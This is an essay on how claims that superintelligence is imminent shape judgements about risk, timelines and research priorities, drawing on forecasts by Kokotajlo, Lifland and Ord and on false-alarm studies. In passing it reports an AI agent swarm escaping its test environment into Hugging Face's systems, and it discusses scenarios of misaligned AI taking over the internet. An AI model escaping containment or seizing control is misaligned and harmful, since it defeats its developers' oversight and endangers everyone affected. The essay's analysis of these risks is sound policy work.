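# How claims that superintelligence is imminent affect judgement about risk and priorities

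## What an urgency claim says

An urgency claim is an assertion that an event is near, that its stakes are very high, and that a particular response must begin now because the chance to respond is closing. People who build, study and govern artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly make such claims in public, usually about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some want their own country or company to build it first, some want everyone to slow down, and some want governments to ban it. Critics reply that talk of an imminent arrival distorts judgement, whichever response it is used to support.

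An urgency claim has four parts. The forecast is that the event is near, and the stake is that it matters enormously. The window is the period in which action can still change the outcome, which the person making the claim believes will soon end. The prescription is what that person thinks should be done.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Imagine an engineer who tells the council of a village below an old dam that the dam will fail this winter, that the flood would destroy the village, that nobody will be able to leave after the first snow, and that the council must spend all its money on a new spillway. The dam might last another forty years, though the village would still be lost if it broke. It might fail this winter without destroying the village, because the reservoir is nearly empty. The first snow may not be the deadline for acting, if the dam's operator can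 lower the water in two days at any time of year. Even if she is right about all three, her advice may still be bad, since a spillway takes three years to build and buses could evacuate the village in an afternoon.

A listener who comes to believe the forecast has therefore accepted only one of the claim's four parts. Suppose the council gives a 50% chance to the dam failing this winter, 80% to the flood then destroying the village, 50% (given both) to the snow ending the chance to act, and 40% (given all that) to the spillway being the best use of the money. The whole claim then has a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%, although no single part looks far-fetched. A cheap precaution can still be worth taking at 8%, or even at 1%, when the possible loss is a whole village, but that argument depends much less on imminence than on the size of the loss and the price of the precaution.

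### The terms

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect. It should be a probability distribution over years (for example, 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035, and 20% for later than 2060 or never), but speakers usually give a single date or say "a few years".

Timelines also differ in which event they predict. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. A very large number of AI systems no smarter than a good engineer might do that, so transformative AI could come well before superintelligence. Superintelligence has looser and stricter meanings. The CBS News article *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* takes its definition, which is close to the one above, from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that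 campaigns on AI risk. The physicist Max Tegmark gave the same reporters the far more demanding example of AI smarter than all eight billion people together, which a forecast based on the petition's definition would not cover.

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems take control of the world from humans. Superintelligence could arrive and leave people in charge, so takeover is part of the stake in an urgency claim, not part of the forecast.

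How much time is left to act depends on the action. The time for passing a law, negotiating a treaty and training a generation of safety researchers will run out at different moments, even if all three concern the same event. An action can also come too early to be useful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that slowing AI down in 2023 would have achieved little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the models of that time for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.) In his view, researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so extra time now would be useful.

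Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives from others. It tends to raise the value of each further contribution. The first person to inspect a dam, for example, usually finds more than the hundredth. Speakers often mention neglectedness between describing the window for action and recommending what to do, as in "it is close and hardly anyone is working on it". That hardly anyone is working on it is a separate factual claim, which can go out of date while the claim that it is close stays true.

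### From Good to the open letters

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in a 1965 paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that can "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever" (quoted by CBS News). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the process is now called recursive self-improvement. People would then never need to invent anything again, he added, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

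This argument does not include a date. Good separately judged it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not affect whether the reasoning is sound. Its doubtful step is the one from "a better machine" to "an explosion", since each improvement may be harder than the last, in which case progress would be slow or level off. Good also urged haste, opening the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

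Later writers kept the mechanism but changed the date and the advice. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, forecast in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made Good's proviso about control its main subject. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by laboratory heads and their critics, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement said what was at stake but gave no date and almost no advice, which may be why people with opposite plans could sign it.

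### The statements of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a thread on X that the people who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, only four months of that were at Anthropic, and his post had more than 125 million views. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

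Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon had said "could" without giving a probability, and his deadline was several years earlier. Hubinger also thinks the risk from present models is low.

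In his thread, Coxon briefly describes why people who share his fear keep building. He wrote that colleagues at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. That conclusion follows from imminence only if someone more careless would otherwise get there first, and if a careful builder's arrival makes the careless one less dangerous. Coxon calls the result a "hubristic gamble" that only someone extraordinarily confident that no better course exists should take. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

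President Donald Trump also wants to build first, but his concern is that a rival might win. Two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI and of Elon Musk, Trump told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, though he conceded that the technology has "some bad elements" and needs care (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). By "superintelligence" Trump evidently means the AI that already exists. His version of the claim therefore depends on believing that the race is on and that second place is worth little,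 and it doesn't require a forecast of a machine that outthinks everyone.

Amodei's essay of 12 September argues for slowing down, and it has all four parts of an urgency claim. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He attaches no probability to this, and by his own account the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage. He argues that if developers had even "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside every leading company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies,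 then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published on 30 November, goes further on law by proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It calls a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is the builders' premise, used here within an argument for going slower. Chinese commentary has taken that premise as the real point. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the newspaper Global Times describing the September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

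Asked on 16 September how long Congress had to act, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). This was an estimate of the time left to act, though people often repeat it as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. On that question, Hinton cited researchers who expect it in "only a few years", whereas earlier forecasts had been thirty or fifty. The time to act is presumably shorter because safeguards have to be in place before the systems they are meant to control. Republican senator John Kennedy, speaking at the briefing that day, gave a reason for concern that didn't depend on either estimate. He said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be enough to take the danger seriously,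 as the Korean broadcaster SBS News reports in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that superintelligence "is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year will matter greatly. A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the company's Claude model, but nobody had yet verified the proof. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang doubts people could keep control over unconstrained self-improvement. He also objects to the industry's assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, which he calls a "particular form of lazy thinking". His claim includes a forecast, a stake and a time window, along with a prescription that the industry depart "meaningfully"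 from its default path. In replies collected by Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang gave no hint of what he had in mind and did not offer to slow Meta down. Within hours, others had proposed specific measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause and a ban, and Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China.

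Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, writing on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back some of their own work; Anthropic, for example, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

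Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that has drafted bills against superintelligence for British and American legislators. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing development would do nothing about the threat, because no human can control superintelligence. He wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home but leave other AI development alone. They would use bilateral agreements, deterrence and Western control over advanced chips to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

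Miotti and Amodei expect superintelligence at about the same time, but they disagree about whether a year or two of extra work could make it controllable. If it could, Amodei's delay would make superintelligence safer. Otherwise, delay would only postpone the loss of control, and Miotti is right that pacing does not address the problem. The case for a ban does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, because a machine that nobody can control would be as bad in 2060 as in 2028. The timeline only determines how soon the ban has to be in force.

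**AI as ordinary technology.** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but he writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation changes where that is. He thinks the state should regulate AI companies as it regulates others, and that a company that leads the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public should not set the pace. Karpf concludes from this that the usual regulatory tools are enough, while Wang, who also rejects inevitability, infers from it that the coming year is decisive.

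Other sceptics dispute the forecast. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects human-level skill in all areas to take years, if not decades. The same article reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates one to ten years. By November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) was reporting that some experts thought superintelligence was possible in 2027. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, replying to Wang, denied that there is any risk of superintelligence and said the danger comes from the people who control the software.

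Hinton, Amodei, Miotti and the Anthropic colleagues whom Coxon describes all expect something enormous within years, but they want incompatible things. Their conclusions depend on their premises about rivals, control and what extra time could achieve, and a speaker who argues directly from imminence to a conclusion leaves those premises out. This raises two questions. Does the conclusion follow from imminence once the missing premises are stated? And does believing that the event is imminent make people worse at judging those premises, even if the belief is true?

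## How a range of forecasts becomes a deadline

People who hear that superintelligence is four years away have usually been given one number from a forecast that contains many. A forecaster spreads probability over several decades, a journalist prints a single year, and an official or funder then has to decide what to finish before that year, which has become a deadline the forecaster may never have set.

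*Broad Timelines* (2026), by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, illustrates this loss of information with a real case. The example is a forecast published by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project and is well known for expecting powerful AI early. He forecast when AI will be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His probability curve rises steeply to a peak in 2028, then declines gradually over decades.

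The peak, 2028, is the mode, or most likely year. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, because the many later years, though each less likely, together held most of the probability. His median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He could truthfully have answered "2028", "2030" or "between next year and the second half of the century", and his listeners would have made very different plans depending on which answer they heard.

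Ord also sorts the forecast by US presidential term. The probabilities are 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Kokotajlo therefore thinks there is a 65% chance that a planner who prepares only for the most likely term has prepared for the wrong one. That planner would have no precautions ready for an arrival before January 2029, and would have skipped slow projects that would be useful if the technology comes late. Ord imagines a sharp policymaker looking at the curve and concluding that the forecaster has no idea, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. He thinks this conclusion slightly understates how informative the forecast is, but is still much better than "four years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five.

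Ord gives two reasons why everyone should hold a distribution about this wide. Well-informed people disagree too much for any of them to be confident in a narrow range, and most of them give wide ranges when asked individually. Among the leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide. Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

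People who worry about AI, and people who sell it, often say that it could transform the world in a few years. Sceptics reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution, which puts about a one in five chance on the next five years, so some of the disagreement about timelines disappears.

### The year in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027. In the worse of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The launch post described the authors as "highly uncertain". US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

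Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started drafting in January 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 by February 2025. The group kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the single year he thought most likely, and also, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031. When *AI 2027* was published, the best-known date in the debate was therefore earlier than its lead author's median and four years earlier than Lifland's.

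Lifland later described the method in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He and his co-authors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the scenario's AI adopts. A story built this way is very unlikely to come true as a whole, even if each of its main turns is the best single guess.

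Most of this was missing when newspapers covered the group's new forecasting model in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* described Kokotajlo as rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie called the forecast a deadline in its headline, *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by stating that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, and reported that he now expected superintelligence in 2034.

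Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, list mistakes in newspaper coverage of their forecasts. Several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which makes an unchanged forecast look as if it has moved. Some had also taken the default output of the group's website for Kokotajlo's opinion, when it used Lifland's parameters. Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years later, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so the reporters were not solely to blame.

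Companies can be vaguer still. Dario Amodei wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that only some of Anthropic's statements about early 2027 sound like a probability above 50%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI as capable as people in all areas.) Its author expects the prediction to have been clearly proven wrong by the middle of 2027, but without a stated probability nobody can say how much that should count against Anthropic.

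In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another essay with a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo stressed to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produce a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the plan is a proposal and not a prediction. Anyone who reads 2040 as his new forecast will repeat the January mistake with a less suitable number, since 2040 is only a proposed date.

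### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones that headlines often treat as one. The first, an Automated Coder, is AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The later milestone is the expert-level AI in the curve that Ord discusses. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, asks about two systems that it defines itself. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at forecasting). Its test is demanding because AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

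| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI equal to top experts | about mid-2029 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | AI equal to top experts | about mid-2033 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
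| Ord, July 2026 | transformative AI | 2038 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

The gap between 2028 and 2050 comes partly from disagreement about the speed of progress and partly from asking about different things. Metaculus's general system, for instance, must be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, which an Automated Coder need not do. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The year 2050 assumes that they will, a condition that a headline would omit. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' forecast is closer to a 40% chance by 2050.

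Nearly everyone who has kept records has moved a long way towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Over five years, the Metaculus community cut its expected wait for AGI from about fifty years to about five, although its forecast of October 2032 suggests that the steep fall has ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025, then reversed in spring 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the expert-level milestone forward by about a year and a half. The main evidence was the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that it doubled every five and a half months.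 Kokotajlo now estimates four months and Lifland four and a half.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the AI Futures Project blog had listed no newer revision by 24 November. The update includes a model simple enough to work by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes the gain log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so it would reach 19 in the spring of 2028.

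The starting figure is very uncertain, though. A METR study found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks are too low, while an internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4. Changing only the starting figure from 1.04 to 4 moves the date from spring 2030 to autumn 2027, two and a half years earlier.

The group's August update also changed its forecasts to assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen as a common error. The AI Futures Project avoids this error by stating its assumption openly, but a reader who copies only the date will make it. If the slowdown that Amodei wants took place, the AI would arrive later than these dates even if the forecasts were sound.

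Many cautious forecasts of AI progress have been too low. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasts for that year that were too high, and reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to make the more aggressive forecasts. It suggests that forecasters as a whole probably shouldn't change their minds much as a result. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait for human-level AI, if high scores are a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

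### Whether the range should be narrower

Some readers of Ord's essay thought he was being too humble. One argued that he should at least have narrowed his range to roughly Lifland's, because the long estimates he relied on had weak foundations. By this reader's count, Kokotajlo's forecast put the chance of expert-level AI within ten years at 62% or even 73%. Another reader answered that Ord's median was only two or three years later than Lifland's. That was about right in March 2026, but Lifland moved his median earlier in April, which widened the gap to nearly five years.

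The August update supplies better evidence for narrowing the range of forecasts. The group now predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive by three methods, based on METR's time horizons, the speed-up of programmers and the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. If coding really is the step that sets off I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, the explosion would then follow on a fairly predictable schedule.

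The three methods are not independent evidence, however, because the same person chose the parameters for each. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's output overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. More importantly, the methods agree about programming, while Ord's transformative AI also needs abilities that can't be checked quickly and automatically. He argues that nobody knows what time horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to AGI. It seems reasonable to hold a fairly narrow range of dates for the Automated Coder and a wide one for AI that could take over the world.

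New data won't necessarily narrow the range. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, one contributor expects uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive to fall, on average, over the course of a year, but notes that slow progress could increase it, because the probability would then spread over more of the distant years.

Ord worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" may take it as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient, provided that some expert finds it credible. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts within a year, and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case there are ten years to build them. Ord also warns against waiting until the uncertainty is resolved, because he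 expects that to happen only when the events are upon us, too late for anything but the crudest responses. How to divide effort between early and late dates is a separate problem, because it depends on how valuable the work would be in each case as well as how likely each date is.

### When the named year passes

Ord predicts that some of the people who heard about *AI 2027* will spend 2027 declaring its authors discredited. He writes that people treat a named year as the point from which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts that had come due, shows how easily this can happen even to a careful forecaster. The AI researcher Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. The review marks this "False", although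 McLau's forecast also gave a 40% chance that none of them would.

Suppose an observer considers two forecasters equally likely to be right. One gives a 27% chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2028, and the other gives 5%. They therefore give 73% and 95% chances that it won't arrive by then. If it doesn't, the observer's confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.95), or about 43%. If the first had given a 90% chance of arrival, confidence should fall to under 10%. A newspaper that reports the 27% as a firm prediction therefore makes the forecaster likely to lose far more credibility than the evidence warrants.

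The danger would remain even if the current presidential term ended uneventfully. Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay put 28% on that term and 35% on the next. If nothing else had changed, the remaining 72% would be rescaled to 100%, and the next term's share would rise to 49%.

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the classic experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then announced the threat again while he monitored bodily signs of fear such as heart rate. The second announcement frightened them less. The experiments show that fear declines after a false alarm, at least in a laboratory and over a short time, but people who are less afraid may still act on a warning.

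Tornado warnings offer a test outside the laboratory, because about three in four warnings in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, however, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they took protective action. Residents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. Neither study is decisive, because Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties but not on how people responded to warnings, and the surveys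 relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment that bears more directly on how to publish a forecast. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly improve how well they followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Adding the probability of freezing improved both. This gives some support for publishing the whole distribution, but the participants saw the probability directly rather than through a newspaper. They also had many nights to learn how far to trust the advice, which nobody will have with the arrival of superintelligence.

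Climate policy has already had a dispute about a global deadline. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported that in scenarios limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into "twelve years" to prevent catastrophe. Shinichiro Asayama and four co-authors objected in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2019. They argued that if the date passes without a visible catastrophe, the warning will look like a false alarm, and that people who believe the deadline has been missed may decide further effort is useless. They asked the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly.

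The opposing argument is that some problems can be prevented only for a limited time. In a *Nature* article on climate tipping points, Timothy Lenton and colleagues (2019) defined urgency as the time needed to react divided by the time left to intervene. If the ratio exceeds one, control is lost. They thought the time left to prevent some tipping could already be close to zero, whereas reaching net zero emissions would take at least thirty years. This shows that not every deadline is invented, but it does not justify a precise date, because the time left is uncertain and should be entered in the calculation as a range.

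The comparison with AI is imperfect because the climate date marks progress towards a limit that governments chose, and missing it by a little means a little more warming. The year in *AI 2027* is part of a story about a single event, so the public will probably judge it as either right or wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) instead compares the pace of real events with the scenario's, and puts progress on the measurable items at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August the group raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in the middle of 2027, a few months later than in the scenario. The group also recorded failures that a single figure for pace would hide. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026, and the survey the group had chosen to track how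 much the public cares about AI had shown no change.

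## Whether an early date makes work now more valuable

Someone who gives transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 can still have good reason to spend most of their effort preparing for that case. This depends on leverage, which is how much good a given amount of work or money does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Suppose a year of safety research would reduce the risk of AI takeover five times as much if AI arrives by 2030 as if it arrives later. Research aimed at the early arrival then has a value of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for research aimed at the later one. If leverage were only three times as great in the early case, the value of preparing for it would fall to 0.6, below the 0.8 for the later case. The two values are equal when early leverage is four times as great, because the later arrival is four times as likely.

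Most plans do some good at more than one date, so the full calculation adds up the dates:

value of a plan = Σ (probability of a date × leverage of the plan if that date is true)

A four-year doctorate is almost useless if superintelligence arrives before the student graduates, but may be very useful if it arrives in 2040. Forecasts give only the probability of each date. Anyone who says "AI is close, so we should work on the early scenarios" is also judging how much difference work can make in those scenarios, usually without saying so.

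### Ord's advice in 2014

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), a paper by Toby Ord for the Global Priorities Project, is an early attempt to describe how the value of work changes with its timing. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord begins with an effect he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later find that the danger lay in some other kind of AI, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

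Other effects favour starting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. People who acquire skills early have longer to use them. Recruitment compounds, and Ord guessed that an hour spent on it early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, as a skyscraper's tenth floor does for its ninth. He was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew needed a head start of only a couple of years.

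Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mainly on strategy, training and recruitment, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He based this advice on the assumption that most of the danger from AI was at least 25 years away, because the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of 174 experts was 2040. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, twelve years away. With less time left, the difficulty of foreseeing which research will be useful is a weaker objection to doing it now, and recruitment has less time to compound.

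One of the paper's first readers objected that a movement needs something to form around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. This objection had nothing to do with dates, and Ord had already partly allowed for it. He accepted that some early research could be worthwhile because it would give the subject academic credibility and help with fundraising.

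### Why early dates might have more leverage

The most common argument that an early date makes work now more valuable is that few people currently work on AI safety. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, those people will have done most of the safety work that anyone ever does. If it arrives in 2045, governments and universities will probably have taken up the problem, and somebody else would have done much of what one researcher did in 2026.

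Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He assumed nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will do before they need the answer. An extra year of research is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 1,000 years of research as on one that will receive 10,000.

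Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work on AI arriving "soon", within twenty years, with work on AI arriving in the fifty years after that. He multiplied three ratios, using median guesses from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. These were that the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. By these estimates, an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3) when aimed at the soon scenario, even though most of his colleagues thought it much less likely.

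The figure of 1.5 represents predictability. If AI arrives in the next two years, it will probably come from one of today's leading companies and use something like today's methods, so people can design safeguards for it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes how different 2035 might be. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035, a financial crash may have removed the leading companies, export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own, and mass unemployment may have changed which laws voters will support.

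Superintelligence may also be more dangerous if it arrives early, in which case there would be more risk to reduce. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the nonprofit Forethought. They expect capabilities to rise faster if AI arrives soon, which would leave less time to use weaker, trusted systems to supervise stronger ones.

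However, work isn't always more valuable in a more dangerous scenario. Suppose a team's work multiplies the odds of avoiding takeover by 1.1, whatever the date. If the chance of avoiding it was 90%, the team adds 0.8 percentage points. If it was 50%, the team adds 2.4 points, and if it was 5%, only 0.5. An early date therefore makes the team's work more valuable if it lowers the chance from 90% to 50%, but less valuable if it lowers the chance from 50% to 5%. Someone who is sure that superintelligence in 2027 would be fatal has a reason to work on scenarios in which it arrives later.

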